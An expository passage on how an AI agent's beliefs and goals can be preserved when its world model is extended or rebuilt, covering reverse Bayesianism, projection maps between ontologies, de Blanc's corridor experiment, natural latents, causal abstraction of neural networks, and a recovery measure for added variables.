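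An agent can keep the standard rule by including a catch-all possibility, such as "some other cause", from the start. In Schipper's illustration, someone drawing balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with 1/4 and a new colour with 1/4. When a green ball appears, they divide the 1/4 for a new colour between green and the colours still unseen. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism in this way and treats all awareness growth as refinement. Steele and Stefánsson reply that an agent may well entertain a catch-all, but that it is far from obvious that rationality requires one.

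A catch-all such as "some other cause" also does not predict any particular log entry, so the robot cannot calculate how well it fits the evidence. *Unintended Consequences* models an agent that knows it is unaware of something, and gives the unknown a value instead. The prospect of a novel outcome then affects the agent's choice only when the options it understands have low expected payoffs.

The laws of probability do not determine the robot's new beliefs either. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) proves that a probability distribution has uncountably many extensions to a larger set of possibilities. One can assign the new possibilities any total probability α below 1, divide it among them in any way, and multiply every old probability by 1 − α. Distributions that also change the proportions among the old possibilities satisfy the laws too, so the robot needs a further principle to choose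 among them.

### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known candidate is the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) that the ratios between the probabilities of old events stay fixed when awareness grows.

An expansion adds new possibilities to the old ones. If the robot gives a software fault, which it had not considered before, probability 0.2, the old causes share the remaining 0.8. The robot multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.8 to keep their ratio at 3 to 2. A refinement divides an old possibility into finer ones. If the robot learns to distinguish loose connectors from broken wires, the two new probabilities must sum to 0.4, the probability of the possibility that was divided.

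| | Battery | Wiring | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | not represented |
| After expansion | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| After refinement | 0.6 | 0.4 (for example, loose connector 0.3, broken wire 0.1) | not represented |

The name comes from reversing the expansion. If the robot later rules out a software fault, ordinary conditionalization divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8, which restores the original 0.6 and 0.4. In a refinement, the old probabilities do not change, so the rule makes every refinement a belief-preserving extension. For the pump, the rule keeps the probability of "on" at 1/2.

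Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. They build each state out of acts and consequences: a state specifies which consequence every available act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. A third consequence raises the number to nine, of which five are new, while a third act raises it to eight by dividing each old state in two. At every stage of awareness, the agent maximizes expected utility. Three further axioms connect the stages:

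- *Invariant risk preferences.* A discovery does not change how the agent ranks lotteries with stated odds over outcomes it already knew.
- *Awareness consistency.* If two acts have the same result as each other in every new state, the agent ranks them as it did before, by their results in the old states.
- *Projection consistency.* When old states divide, the agent ranks bets on the resulting groups of finer states as it ranked the same bets on the old states.

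Two bets show how such axioms fix the ratios. One gives the robot 2 units of utility if the battery is at fault, and the other gives 3 units if the wiring is. Each has an expected utility of 1.2, so the robot is indifferent between them. Neither gives any utility if the software is at fault, so awareness consistency requires the robot to remain indifferent after the discovery. 2 · P(battery) must therefore still equal 3 · P(wiring), so the ratio of P(battery) to P(wiring) must still be 3 to 2.

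In the second part of the theorem, the utility function on the larger set of consequences extends the old one, so outcomes the agent already knew keep their utilities. This matters for an agent with a fixed goal, but it follows directly from assuming invariant risk preferences. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent's values survive the discovery and work out what its beliefs must then be, whereas conservative ontology extension has to make the values survive. Schipper reports that an experiment with human subjects could not reject the assumption, though it only made them aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries.

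The rule also covers possibilities that the agent could describe but had wrongly given probability zero. Karni and Vierø's example is a hospital in Panama where French doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. When people understood this link, they had to give a positive probability to a state they had thought impossible. To make room for it, the rule lowers the probabilities of all the other states by the same proportion.

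Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new possibilities should receive. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not prescribe a prior either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice.

### When a new possibility is evidence

Reverse Bayesianism seems reasonable for the robot because learning that software can fail does not appear to favour the battery over the wiring. Steele and Stefánsson describe cases in which a discovery does favour one old possibility over another. In one, someone sees their partner enter a best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less likely relative to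 an ordinary warm friendship, although nothing has changed except that the person has thought of the party.

In their example of a refinement, a cinema may be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. A customer realizes that films also differ in how difficult their language is. The owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy. The customer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

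The robot can face the same situation. Suppose the machine has stood outdoors all winter, and the robot adds a variable for damp, which it had never represented:

1. Before the addition, the probability of a wiring fault is 0.4.
2. The robot judges that a wiring fault has probability 0.7 if the machine is damp and 0.2 if it is dry.
3. Given the winter outdoors, it judges that the machine is damp with probability 0.8.
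4. The probability of a wiring fault is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Reverse Bayesianism requires the answer to stay at 0.4. If the robot keeps its judgments about how damp affects wiring, it can only get 0.4 by lowering the probability of damp from 0.8 to 0.4. It would have to believe that a machine left outside all winter was probably dry, only because it had calculated 0.4 before it considered damp.

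Steele and Stefánsson consider several defences of the rule. Someone could claim that "the wiring is at fault" becomes a different proposition once the agent knows about damp, so no old ratio has changed. This saves the rule, but leaves it almost nothing to apply to. A more tempting defence is that the robot reasoned carelessly at the start, since it knew where the machine had been. But it could not connect the winter outdoors to the wiring until the new variable introduced the concept of damp.

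A third defence divides the episode into two stages. The agent first becomes aware of the new variable and revises its beliefs by reverse Bayesianism, then learns in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing motivates the second stage, because the agent has observed nothing new. This objection is weaker for artificial agents, which often add a variable because some data did not fit and can learn from those data in the second stage. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a general rule of this kind, which reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the conditioning stage is trivial. It also acknowledges that becoming aware is often informative in itself.

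### Restricting the rule

Steele and Stefánsson formulate a weaker principle, awareness rigidity, under which old probabilities stay the same conditional on whatever the agent was certain of before. For the robot, the battery keeps its 0.6 given that the fault lies in the battery or the wiring. Other probabilities may still change. Suppose the robot gave probability 0.3 to the fault being intermittent, and 90% of software faults are intermittent. If it now gives a software fault probability 0.2, the probability of an intermittent fault rises to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Goal variables often change in the same way, because they too take values in the new states as well as the old. In a refinement, however, the agent is still certain of whatever it was certain of before, so awareness rigidity again requires all the old probabilities to stay the same, and the damp machine is a counterexample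 to it too. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it can fail in an expansion.

They conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds for pairs of propositions to which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) examines a formal version, in which a discovery is irrelevant to A and B if the new possibility excludes both, or if conditioning on it leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A software fault excludes both battery and wiring faults, so that ratio stays the same for them. It does not exclude intermittent faults, so the rule does not apply to those.

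For many refinements, this test is circular. The new propositions are "damp" and "dry", and one of them is certain to be true, so conditioning on "damp or dry" changes nothing. The discovery therefore counts as irrelevant exactly when the new ratio already equals the old one. The robot cannot use the test to decide whether to change its belief about the wiring, because it would first have to work out how damp relates to the wiring, which already answers the question.

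Mahtani shows that the restricted rule also goes wrong in some expansions, though it seems to handle this one. A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as the guest knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have probability 0.5. The guest then realizes that there may be another tenant. If every old ratio had to stay fixed, those two propositions would remain equally likely, which would leave zero probability that the other tenant is singing. The restricted rule avoids this by fixing only the ratio of Bob to the landlord. If the other tenant gets 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each, which seems right.

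An observer believes that the tails side of a type of fair coin always shows a lion, then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The old probabilities have the same structure as in the flat example, so the restricted rule allows the same answer, which lowers the probability of heads to 0.4. But the coin is fair, and a different picture on tails does not make tails more likely.

| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge |
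|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Sensible answer for the flat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sensible answer for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could handle both cases, since they are formally alike but need different answers. She attributes the difference to attitudes that people have even to possibilities they have not consciously considered, which guide how their beliefs change. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would hardly be surprised by another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. An agent whose only attitudes are the explicit probabilities in its world model lacks this guidance.

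Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that before applying the rule, the agent must decide which propositions in the new model are the same as which propositions in the old one. A reformulated reverse Bayesianism can then handle Mahtani's cases. Roussos leaves this matching to the agent but recommends disturbing its earlier reasoning as little as possible. In a definition-preserving extension, the projection map can supply the matching. If the map sends "Stonehenge" to the old state "tails", the change is a refinement and tails keeps its probability of 0.5. If the other tenant is a new state outside the old model, the change is an expansion, and the probabilities of Bob and the landlord keep their ratio. The old probabilities are identical in the two cases, so the map has to come from knowledge of coins and flats.

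Schipper's objection concerns the agent's confidence in its original beliefs. In his example, adapted here to the robot, the robot is 90% confident in its usual distribution, with the battery at 0.6, and 10% confident in a rival with the battery at 0.3. It acts on whichever single distribution it considers most likely. After a refinement, it sees ten equally good ways to extend the usual distribution, each with weight 0.09, but only one way to extend the rival, with weight 0.10. The rival's extension is now the most likely, so the battery drops from 0.6 to 0.3, even though every extension satisfies reverse Bayesianism. The drop occurs because the robot picks one distribution. If it averaged them by weight, the battery would be at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57 both before and after the refinement. Schipper treats the example as a reason to generalize the rule, and expects it to become more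 useful in economics.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, asks whether the usual arguments for conditionalization could also support a rule for awareness growth. These arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they lead to different rules for awareness growth, some too weak and some too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains an agent's response to new possibilities much less than its response to new evidence.

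### Which beliefs an agent may hold fixed

The compromise between a frozen and a free world model protects the variables in an agent's goal. Fixing the agent's beliefs about those variables too would prevent a new concept from changing its estimate of how well it is doing, but this is safe only where the new variable carries no evidence about them. The agent usually cannot know that before it has considered how the variables are related. A rule that fixes the probabilities themselves cannot accommodate an expansion, because 0.6 and 0.4 leave nothing for a software fault. A rule that fixes only their ratio works in that case, but it makes the robot misjudge the damp machine if the goal depends on whether the wiring is sound. The goal needs neither rule, because a fixed projection map already preserves its definition.

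Fixing the beliefs only at the moment of extension does less harm than fixing them permanently. If the robot adds damp while keeping its probability for wiring at 0.4, and later measures the damp directly, conditionalization correctly changes that probability to 0.7 or 0.2. If it never gets a measurement, it keeps a wrong estimate of a variable it cares about and makes worse decisions as a result.

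How an agent hears of a possibility can also be evidence. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who offers contracts to a better-informed agent. The agent may reveal new possibilities for strategic reasons, so the model applies reverse Bayesianism only to the agent types that the principal cannot rule out after the disclosure. If the company that installed the wiring is the one to mention software faults, the robot has some reason to suspect the wiring. A fixed ratio would prevent it from drawing that conclusion. But if the robot can revise its estimates freely, an outsider could shift them by choosing which possibilities to mention, and the robot's only protection is to model the outsider's motives correctly.

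## How the goal is evaluated in the enlarged model

However an agent revises its beliefs after adding a variable, it also needs a utility for every state it can now describe. A projection map provides one. If q gives the old state that each new state s* counts as, and U is the agent's original utility function, then the utility of s* is

U*(s*) = U(q(s*)).

The agent evaluates a state of the enlarged model by translating it into a state of the old model and applying the original utility function. Suppose a diamond maximizer started with the atomic records of AIXI-atomic and now has a model of nuclei and electrons. Its map q turns each nucleus and its electrons into an atomic record, with the number of protons as the atom's type and the shared electrons as its bonds. The original function then counts the records of type 6 that are bonded to four others of type 6.

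To compare actions, the agent averages these utilities over the new states. For an action a, the expected utility is

Σ P*(s* | a) · U(q(s*)) = Σ P*(q⁻¹(s) | a) · U(s),

where the first sum runs over new states and the second over old ones. P* is the probability in the new model, and q⁻¹(s) is the set of new states that count as s. The old model contributes a list of states and their utilities, but no predictions. Unlike AIXI-atomic, an agent with a projection map can therefore believe in nuclei and still count carbon atoms.

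New states that correspond to the same old state have the same utility. If q ignores neutrons, the diamond maximizer values a diamond of carbon-14 exactly as much as one of carbon-12. The maximizer can still use the difference in its plans. Carbon-14 decays, so an agent that wants diamond to last has a reason to build with carbon-12.

### States the map does not cover

Armstrong's framework contains the same construction, with reward functions in place of utility functions. He calls a reward function R* on the new environments a refactoring of the old reward function R if R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every new environment e* where his map q is defined. Since q is defined on only a subset of the new environments, the equation determines R* completely on that subset but allows any values outside it. In the earlier case of the removed pump, for example, the old rewards don't constrain the reward for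 "removed".

To narrow the choice, Armstrong asks for a natural refactoring, meaning one that is simple in some suitable sense. If the reward was the momentum of an object, and momentum still makes sense in the new model, the natural refactoring is momentum. The goal carries over if there is exactly one natural refactoring. If there are none or several, Armstrong says the refinement splinters the reward function. He doesn't define naturalness further, so this condition describes a good outcome but doesn't give a program a way to test for it.

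Designers could instead assign a fixed low utility in advance to every state outside the map. The agent would then avoid those states, including any that its designers would have liked.

### Working out an unknown map

So far, the agent has started with a map between its two models. De Blanc considered an agent that has two models but no map, and looked for a procedure to construct one from the models' structure.

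His procedure applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each step, the agent outputs a motor symbol (its action), the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, while the probability of each sensor symbol depends only on the new state. A model with n states therefore consists of one n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and one output matrix A, which gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ must use the same actions and sensor symbols, because the procedure has no other way to connect them.

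The map φ from O₁ to O₀ may be uncertain. For each new state, it gives a probability distribution over the old states, and the new utility becomes an average:

U*(s*) = Σ φ(s | s*) · U(s).

If φ gives probability 1 to a single old state for every new state, this is the same as U(q(s*)).

De Blanc wanted φ to ignore how the states are labelled and to match them exactly if the two models have the same structure, or nearly exactly if their structures are nearly the same. His procedure therefore also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and tries to make each model simulate the other. To predict the result of action x in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply x there and translate the result back. The matrix for these steps is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and it should be close to the new model's own matrix, T₁ˣ. The same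 should hold with the models exchanged. The two models should also predict similar sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)). This is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q gives probability zero to something that P considers possible. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The procedure picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

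Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra matrix in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the dimensions incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.) To find the minimum, his program used hill-climbing, starting with random matrices and repeatedly making small changes that reduced the total. This can end at a local optimum, where no small change reduces the total but a very different pair of matrices would.

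### The corridor

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The program found several local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

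| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original utilities of the four squares are (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying this row by the matrix gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. De Blanc notes that this matches intuition.

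The goal transfers exactly, because the agent can see when it has reached the goal. Suppose φ matched the new right end to the old one with probability w. The old model would predict the "right end" symbol there with probability w. This would add a penalty of −log w to the sensor term, and the penalty is zero only if w is 1.

A goal that the agent can't see directly transfers less well. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square, with utilities (0, 0, 1, 0). The same matrix turns these into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent prefers the fourth square and values the third about half as much. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same square, but in the new one they describe different squares. More than one map is defensible, and the procedure produced one that mostly favours "next to the right end". If the designers had meant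 the third square from the left, the agent would stand in the wrong place and assign it full utility.

The two values near one half come from a conflict between the transition matrices. If new square 3 counted as old square 2, a move to the right would come out correctly, but a move to the left would wrongly lead to the left end. If it counted as old square 3, the left move would come out correctly, but the right move would wrongly lead to the right end. Once the ends match, either choice alone gives probability zero to something that certainly happens in the new model. That would make the divergence infinite, so the program has to mix the two.

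This makes 0.496 an odd probability, because an agent in the middle of the new corridor may know exactly where it is, and no observation would tell it whether that square is "really" old square 2 or old square 3. The number is a compromise between two imperfect matches, but the agent treats it as a measure of value, so it considers two periods on the middle square almost as good as one on the fourth.

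De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the old squares, which return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1, but not for the middle square in the new corridor. That square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355). Some loss is unavoidable because the round trip maps five states to four and back.

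Armstrong instead measures how well two models fit under a given relation between their states. His measure is the smallest total change in the two probability distributions that would make them compatible. In the earlier pump example, the agent's probability for "on" rose from 1/2 to 2/3 when it learned about the valve. Making the models agree takes a change of 1/6 for "on" and 1/6 for "off", so the measure is 1/3. The measure could rank candidate relations, but it would not always find the right one. If "on" and "off" both have probability 1/2 in both models, a relation that swaps them scores zero, the best possible score. De Blanc's criterion can rule out that mistake if actions or observations distinguish the two states.

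De Blanc acknowledges that hill-climbing on full matrices is impractical for large models, and he leaves continuous models and changes to the agent's sensors for later work. He suggests that designers could define the utility function on one model they understand and have a program translate it to a family of other models before they switch the agent on. The agent's goal would then be defined in every model in the family. But the designers would have to specify the family in advance, and the goal could again be undefined if the truth lay outside it.

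### Keeping the variable or finding it again

An agent can avoid the search if it keeps the old variable as a separate component of its model. A state of the enlarged model is then a pair (x, y), where x contains the old variables and y the new ones, and the projection map is q(x, y) = x. When the robot from the previous section adds damp to its model, it keeps its variable for the wiring and only learns new laws that connect wiring to damp. Its utility function reads the same variable as before. Armstrong's feature extensions work this way.

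A drawback of this design is that the model may contain two descriptions of the same thing, for example carbon atoms and the protons in their nuclei. The agent must keep the two descriptions consistent, and it needs laws that predict the old one as well as the new one.

Alternatively, the agent might rebuild its whole model, for example by training a new neural network on all its data because the network predicts better or runs faster. Nothing in the new model is labeled "pump", so someone has to find the variable again, if the model still contains it. Two bodies of theory give conditions under which the variable can be found.

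### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob also applies when Alice is replaced by an agent's old model and Bob by its new one. They call its two conditions mediation (X₁ and X₂ are independent given the hidden variable) and redundancy (each of X₁ and X₂ alone determines the variable). A variable that meets both is a natural latent. For example, X₁ might be the hum of a pump's motor and X₂ the rise of water in a distant tank. If each alone reveals whether the pump is on, and they are otherwise unrelated, then "the pump is on" is a natural latent.

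If the new hidden variables satisfy mediation, they determine any old variable that is a natural latent. A short argument shows why in the exact case:

1. By redundancy, the old variable equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂).
2. For any fixed value of the new hidden variables, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. They are also always equal. Two independent quantities can be certain to be equal only if neither of them varies.
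4. Each value of the new hidden variables therefore goes with exactly one value of the old variable.

The resulting function, from new values to old ones, is a projection map for that variable. The argument also suggests that the agent can compute it by setting the new hidden variables to some value, using the new model to predict the sound of the motor, and applying f₁ to the prediction. The agent doesn't have to understand how the new model works inside. The two models only have to agree about X₁ and X₂.

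Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, with errors measured in bits of entropy. (A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit.) In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. All biases of the coin are equally likely at the start. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median nearly satisfies redundancy, because the second batch usually gives the same median as the first. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain once Carol knows the second batch. By the theorem, the bias must determine the median to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. If an agent's goal referred to "mostly heads" and a better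 model replaced this with a bias, the agent could recover the old variable almost completely.

Nearly all of the error comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, where the median is almost equally likely to fall on either side. The bound holds on average over the coins Carol expects to meet, so it would no longer apply to an agent whose actions made nearly fair coins common.

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents wherever a system preserves some quantity over a long period and scrambles everything else, because its early and late states then share information about that quantity and little else. Many possible goal variables are not shared in this way. If an agent's goal depends on a serial number stamped in one place that leaves no other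 trace, a new model could explain everything else in the room without any variable that determines the number.

Even when the theorem applies, the function it guarantees may be very complicated. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly about how the world is structured. He treats the claim that evolution or training produces systems whose internal organization reflects this structure as separate and non-trivial. If that claim holds for a rebuilt model, the old variable should be fairly easy to locate. If not, the variable may be recoverable in principle but spread across the whole model.

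### Agreement under interventions

Natural latents concern what an agent predicts when it observes the world, but an agent also changes the world. If it heats one end of a container of gas, the two ends no longer have the same temperature, and the agent can no longer infer the state of one end from the other. Causal abstraction is stricter and requires the old and new models to agree also about the effects of interventions, which set a variable to some value regardless of what would normally determine it.

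Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider a detailed low-level model, a simpler high-level model and a function τ that turns low-level states into high-level ones. For an agent that has enlarged its model, the new model is the low-level one, the old model is the high-level one, and τ is the projection map. One can then predict the result of an intervention in old terms by two routes. One route carries out the intervention in the new model and translates the result. The other translates the intervention and carries it out in the old model. The old model is an abstraction of the new one only if both routes lead to the same state:

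τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ′(u), ω(i)).

Here M_L and M_H are the two models, u is the setting of the background factors, i is the intervention, and τ′ and ω translate u and i into old terms.

In one example, 99 people vote on a proposal, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and within each group everyone responds to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with a total for each group and the overall count with the winner. Running an advertisement in the detailed model and then summarizing the votes gives the same result as running it in the high-level model. Forcing one person to vote yes has no clear translation, because it does not set the group's total to a particular number. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such cases as partial interventions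 on the high-level variable.

An earlier definition let people choose ω and the probabilities freely. Beckers and Halpern show that it can classify two unrelated models as abstractions of each other. This happens whenever each model allows no interventions and gives probability 1 to a single state, and the map sends every state to that single state in the other model. Their own definition derives ω from τ and doesn't depend on the probabilities. A similar problem can arise when an agent's models are matched on a narrow set of situations, since almost any map can pass a test that covers very little.

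They also describe a case where the stricter condition fails although the map is good. The low-level model contains the velocity v, height h and mass m of an object, and the high-level model contains only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If all three low-level variables are 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. Doubling the mass doubles both. But the high-level model has no variable for mass, and knowing the mass alone doesn't rule out any combination of energies, so the intervention translates into doing nothing. The energies therefore stay the same in the high-level model, which disagrees with the low-level result.

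This case shows that causal abstraction is a stricter condition than evaluating a goal requires. An agent whose goal is to keep kinetic energy low can compute ½mv² in every state of the new model, including those where it has changed the mass. Its old model was wrong about what affects kinetic energy, but its definition of kinetic energy still applies. If every extension had to agree with the old model about the effects of all interventions, the agent could never discover a new cause of anything it cared about. Agreement under interventions is more useful as evidence when looking for a lost variable, because a component of the new model that responds to the known interventions as the old variable did is probably the right one.

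### Looking for a variable in a neural network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to neural networks. It aligns each high-level variable with a cluster of low-level variables and a function that computes its value from the cluster, so the high-level variable need not correspond to any single neuron. In one example, a small model takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if both are 1. The model treats the inputs as the coordinates of a point and rotates the point by 20 degrees to get two intermediate variables. Neither intermediate variable matches either input, but rotating them back recovers both.

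Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions. Suppose they think a component of a network represents whether the pump is on. They run the network on a situation where the pump is off, but replace that component's value with its value from a run where the pump was on. If they are right, the network should now predict that the tank fills. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such tests in which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

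The test can detect errors that measuring accuracy would miss. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that always gives the right answer but fails an interchange intervention, so under the proposed alignment it does not work the way the high-level model describes. A rebuilt world model could also predict everything correctly without containing the goal variable where its designers expect it.

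A high score can also mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an alignment that can use any invertible function can match any network to any algorithm that performs the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce every output. Both assumptions are roughly true of many networks in use.

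Their experiments suggest that such alignments can also be learned in practice. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task in which the model reads about two people and predicts which of them receives something. A flexible non-linear alignment matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random weights. It also succeeded with smaller trained models that could not do the task, so the match evidently came from the alignment itself. With linear alignments, the match became close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

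A function that recovers the old variable from a rebuilt model must therefore be simple enough that it could not have produced the variable by itself. Requiring it to be linear achieves this, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear function would miss those. They know of no principled way to balance the function's complexity against its accuracy. Even a simple function that passes every test may output something other than the goal variable once the agent starts to act on it. An agent that keeps the old variable as a separate component doesn't have to search for it, which is a strong reason to prefer that design where possible.

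### Which model should make the plans

The same choice arises when an AI system has to serve a person whose ontology differs from its own. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, considered a system that has inferred a person's ontology and a utility function defined on it, and compared ways the system could then plan.

One way is to choose the plan that looks best in the person's ontology. The system contributes its ability to search, so it might, for instance, solve a logic puzzle whose answer the person could check but not find. But it predicts the results of each plan as the person would, so it doesn't use anything it knows that the person doesn't. In the earlier watering example, such a planner would send the truck and succeed 70% of the time, while a planner that knew about the valve could succeed 88% of the time.

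The other way is to predict with the system's own ontology and evaluate through a map. Taylor's formula is the same as de Blanc's, except that it applies to whole histories. The map assigns each history in the system's ontology to histories in the person's ontology, and the utility of the original history is the expected value of the person's utility function over those histories. This makes full use of what the system knows, but the evaluation depends entirely on the map. If the person values their own autonomy, for example, the map must assign low autonomy to every history in which the system manipulates them, even in ways they have never imagined. Taylor concluded that the map would have to be extremely powerful and reliable, and was therefore pessimistic about the approach.

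Taylor also rejected the shortcut of inferring the person's utility function directly in the system's ontology. Suppose the person miscalculates because they don't know about quantum physics. A system that assumes they share its ontology has to conclude that they either wanted the wrong answer or made an unexplained error. To explain the error properly, it would need a model of the person's ontology.

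Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to the more basic assumption that high-level facts are a coarse-graining of low-level ones, so that a projection map can produce the high-level description by leaving out detail. He argued that much human knowledge doesn't have this form. Facts about his dog follow in principle from the physical data and the laws of physics, but people don't represent them that way, and it isn't a convenient way to understand them. He would find it "surprising in the extreme" if coarse-graining were the only way that complex beliefs work. He also doubted the value of solving special cases, since any successful method for learning what people want would have to deal with differences in ontology anyway.

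Taylor agreed that coarse-grained facts would not be enough, and said the aim was a broader kind of multi-level model, which would represent concepts at several levels of abstraction. The high-level facts would probably not be functions of the low-level ones. Taylor wanted at least one concrete example of a model that keeps the concept of diamond while it learns new physics, and suggested that a few researchers might produce useful models for such goals within a few years.

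Christiano's objection is most serious for an agent that has to compute its old variable from a rebuilt model. If "dog" is not a function of the physical state, or is a function too complicated to find, the agent has no usable map to recover. An agent that keeps "dog" as a separate variable is better off, because its map only has to read that variable, and the laws connecting it to physics can be loose or incomplete. But the looser these laws are, the less the agent's new knowledge of physics helps it predict what will happen to the dog. Diamond can almost be defined in terms of protons and electrons, so Taylor's more modest aim seems reasonable in that case.

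## How much capability added variables can recover

An agent can keep its goal variables and learn new laws around them, but the laws may be too loose to improve its decisions. To measure what new variables are worth, one can compare three agents with the same utility function. The frozen agent has only the old variables, the extended agent has the old variables and some new ones, and the best achievable agent makes the best decisions that the situation allows. If L is an agent's expected loss, the extension closes this share of the gap:

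recovery = (L_frozen − L_extended) / (L_frozen − L_best).

A recovery of 0 means that the new variables made no difference, and a recovery of 1 means that no further improvement is possible. The measure is a ratio of differences, so it stays the same if the losses are expressed in a different unit.

### A machine that sometimes fails

Suppose a machine fails on any given day with probability 0.2. A failure costs 10, and a repair costing 3 prevents it, so repairing is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 0.3. The frozen agent never repairs and expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 a day.

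The agent then adds a variable for vibration. The machine vibrates on 30% of days, and it fails with probability 0.6 on those days and 0.02/0.7, or about 0.029, on the others. The overall failure rate is still 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.029 = 0.2, so the extension preserves the agent's old belief. But the agent now repairs the machine whenever it vibrates, which costs 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and accepts the remaining failures, which cost 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

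| Agent | When it repairs | Expected daily loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never | 2.0 | 0% |
| Extended with vibration | When the machine vibrates | 1.1 | 64% |
| Perfect foresight | Only before a failure | 0.6 | 100% |

Perfect foresight may be too demanding a standard. If nothing predicts failures better than vibration does, the best achievable loss is 1.1 and the extension recovers all the loss that can be recovered. An agent with a free world model and the same sensor would also lose 1.1. An extended agent can in principle add every variable that a free agent could learn, so keeping the old variables doesn't by itself make its predictions worse.

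A new variable can improve an agent's predictions without recovering any capability. If the probability of failure were 0.25 with vibration and 0.18 without it, the agent would predict failures slightly better, but it would still never repair because both probabilities are below 0.3.

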